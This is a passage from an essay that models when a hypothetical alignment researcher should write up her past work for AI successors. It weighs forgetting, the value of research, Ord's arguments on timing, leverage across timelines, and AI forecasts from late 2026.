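Ruth will also forget things. Suppose her record loses 20% of its value for each year she delays writing it. If she still leaves all the writing until the end, the best amount of writing time falls from 225 hours to 206 with six months left, 188 with a year and 115 with three years. But three more years of research would also give her more to write about.

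She could avoid the loss by writing sooner, but then she would have to put off some research, and an hour of research yields 1 unit less for each year she delays it. So if she knows the date, she should write something now only if waiting a year would reduce the record's value by more than 1 unit per hour of writing. The first hour of writing yields 2 units, and a year of ordinary forgetting would reduce that by 20%, or only 0.4 units, which isn't enough to justify writing a full page today. A ten-minute voice memo needs to save only a sixth of a unit, so it is worth making for almost anything she is likely to forget.

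The model so far includes only AI readers, but Ruth's colleagues could use her records right away, and the same rule applies to them. If an hour of notes would help them as much each year as an hour of new results, she should write the notes now. If it would help them half as much, she should wait, unless what she would forget by then makes up the difference. Longer timelines don't change this comparison, but they give colleagues more years to use the notes, so a larger share of the notes' benefit goes to people.

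### Losing the job in pieces

The model also assumes that AI takes over all the work at the same time. Africa estimates that AI will do nearly all clearly specified work by March 2027 but won't make a comparable leap in formalization before about September 2027, though it might make people about twice as productive at formalization.

Ruth therefore has several handoffs to prepare for. In the next few months, AI agents may need her instructions for building a balanced dataset, which they could follow while she is still working on a definition of deception. She can wait to write up her reasons for choosing monitoring until AI is close to choosing research directions. With gradual automation, some of the writing is needed sooner and the rest can be spread out.

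Her remaining research also becomes more valuable once agents run her experiments, because she can spend her time on the questions they are worst at. AI will take longer to redo that work. If AI needs a year after the handoff to redo it, instead of six months, the best amount of documentation falls from 225 hours to 123. If it needs two years, she shouldn't write up old work at all.

AI assistance before the handoff affects both activities. If it doubles how much research she can do in an hour but doesn't help her write, she should write for about 111 hours. If it only doubles her writing speed, as it may for researchers with tidy files, she should write for about 186 hours, in which she could write what used to take 372. If it doubles both, she should write for about 123 hours, and she would write slightly more than she would have in 225 hours without help.

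### How much the record is worth

The value of the record matters more than any of this, and it is also the number Ruth knows least about. The best amount changes as follows when she knows the date and writes last:

| Value of a complete record | Best amount of writing |
|---|---|
| 800 units | 341 hours |
| 400 units | 225 hours |
| 200 units | 111 hours |
| 100 units | None |

If there is a 50% chance that no one will ever use her notes, their expected value halves and she should write for 111 hours. At 75%, she shouldn't write any. The experiments with AI agents are a reason to choose a low figure, because records improved the strongest models' final results only a little.

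New results can also guide later AI, as Nesov argued about unfinished agendas. Suppose each hour of research yields an extra half unit at the handoff because AI continues from it. The best amount of time to spend writing about old projects then falls to 123 hours. If the extra yield were 1.5 units, it would fall to zero. She would still spend some of her research hours writing, but about her current work instead of her old probe.

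The smooth curve in the model probably undervalues Ruth's first few hours of writing. In the model, the first hour is worth only 2 units, but it could be worth 20 if she starts with whatever is most useful and quickest to record. That would make it a good use of her time on any of the timelines above.

### Older advice about timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one general reason to work on such risks later and four reasons to do some kinds of work earlier.

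The reason for waiting is what he called nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly, so someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. The four kinds of work that gain from an early start are:

- "course setting", which means finding out that a field is going the wrong way and changing direction
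- self-improvement, such as training that makes all later work better
- growth, such as recruiting people who then recruit others
- research with serial depth, in which each stage has to wait for the one before

Ord thought these effects could be very large. Specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of its later value, while an hour spent on growth or course setting might achieve ten times as much. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, so he advised people to focus on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leave more of the specific research until later.

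Documentation is a bit like growth in Ord's sense, because it makes later workers more productive. An hour spent recruiting in 2014 could lead to a hundred hours of other people's work, partly because the recruits would start recruiting too. But Ruth's notes for AI don't multiply like that before the handoff, so she gains little by starting them early. Nearsightedness is another reason to write them late, because by then she'll know which AI systems will read them and what those systems still get wrong.

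Some of Ruth's notes are closer to course setting. If three colleagues are about to test lie detectors on datasets with the same flaw as hers, she should tell them this week. Serial depth is also a reason to start defining deception now, since each attempt depends on finding out why the previous one failed. Ord was least certain about this effect, and the business examples he knew of needed a couple of years at most, but even that may be longer than Ruth has.

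The model also conflicts with Ord's advice in one way. It treats early research as the most valuable because people can use the results for longer, whereas Ord was thinking of research whose benefit comes when the danger arrives. If nobody will use Ruth's results before the handoff, research today is worth no more than research next year, and perhaps less, because she'll have better tools by then. In that case she should probably write first, since she would lose nothing by it and might otherwise forget things or run out of time.

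### Whether to plan for the short case

If Ruth isn't sure when AI will automate alignment research, she should consider both how likely each date is and how much difference her work would make if that date turned out to be right. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) calls the second factor leverage and explains why planning for the most likely date could be a mistake.

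People often argue that work has more leverage if timelines are short, because the risk of an AI takeover is higher and fewer people are prepared. Forethought points out that longer timelines also have advantages, since people working on safety would have more time to recruit, raise money and learn what matters. If people avoid a takeover, the future might also be better after a longer timeline, because institutions would have had longer to prepare for everything else.

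The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two contributors estimated how good the future would be in each case if AI didn't take over. One rated it 29% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, and the other 54% better. Both rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments might have more control by then. On these figures, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

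Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start work immediately meet this condition. If time is short, the field will run out of skilled people before money and won't have time to train newcomers. Funders should probably plan for dates closer to 2035, when they could spend more money effectively. For work on making the future better if there's no takeover, the note tentatively favours 10 years or more.

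Forethought put little trust in the exact numbers. The two contributors wrote that they could easily have rated the future highest on short timelines if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their main point was that people should multiply the chance of reducing the risk by the value of succeeding.

Ruth has five years of experience and can start today, so by this argument she has some reason to weight short timelines more than their probability alone would justify. In the earlier example, automation came in either six months or three years, and she needed a 61% chance of the early date to justify writing up her past work before then. If her work mattered 1.5 times as much in the six-month case, a 51% chance would be enough, but a 20% chance would still be too low.

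Notes written for an early handoff will also still be available if the handoff comes later. One AI safety researcher has argued that work aimed at short timelines generally transfers quite well to longer ones, and that work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to shorter ones. The claim about short-timeline work seems right for an account of a faulty dataset but more doubtful for a plan built around the AI models of 2026.

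### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasters revised their dates in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a roughly twofold speed-up. According to Lorica, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up in messier research may be smaller. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations.

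Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used the assessment to forecast a "superhuman AI researcher". At roughly this point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All of the forecasters, who work on the AI Futures Project, now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They reached this view partly by comparing several methods:

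| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

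The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since several methods use data from the same company. The forecasters' views have also moved a lot. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

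In one of the August methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected the gain to double every five months, and thought AI could replace the programmers once it made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the forecast at May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would move the forecast six months earlier, to November 2027.

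The choice of milestone can matter even more. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She defines full automation as the point when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. A much weaker milestone, which she calls adequacy, is the point when AI could make any progress at all without people.

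Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

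Opinions on timelines still differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Before the November revisions, one long-standing writer on these risks gave a median estimate of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of three to 100 years.

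### What the forecasts imply for Ruth

Most of these forecasts concern making AI more capable, which companies pay for and can often score, and none is about alignment research. Africa's forecast comes closest to Ruth's job. In his most aggressive case, AI could do tasks of 15 to 18 days by April 2027, and researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AI systems by the middle of that year.

Suppose Ruth gives a 25% chance that AI will take over her research in June 2027, a 50% chance that it will in December 2027, and a 25% chance that she has until December 2029. These guesses roughly follow the November forecasts and allow for alignment research to lag behind. With the model's original numbers, her best plan is to write for about 8 hours before June and another 50 or so before December. If AI still hasn't taken over her research, she should leave the remaining 175 hours until the end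 of 2029.

The researcher would write for only eight hours, even though she thinks her job will probably be gone within about a year, because the 25% chance of a late date makes an hour of research in June worth more than almost any hour of writing. A colleague who ruled out 2029 and thought the two dates in 2027 equally likely would write for 123 hours before June. Both think AI will probably take over their work by the end of 2027, so how much to write this spring depends on the chance of having much longer as well as on the median forecast.

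A deliberate slowdown would move Ruth closer to the 2029 case. Lifland and colleagues assume in their November forecasts that there won't be one, though they want an industry-wide pause. If a pause began in the spring, Ruth should postpone most of her writing, although her colleagues might then have several more years to use it.

Eight hours is enough for 48 ten-minute memos, which would probably cover every project she has abandoned in five years and her reasons for choosing monitoring. She should record them in January rather than June. The instructions for building a balanced dataset should come next, because agents may soon be able to use them.

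After that, she can watch for signs that AI is close to automating her research. Every month or two, she could give a new AI model a one-page description of an unpublished project she has just finished and see whether it can do the project without her. If it succeeds on several of them, including one where she had to change the question halfway through, she should stop starting new projects and spend the next eight weeks writing.
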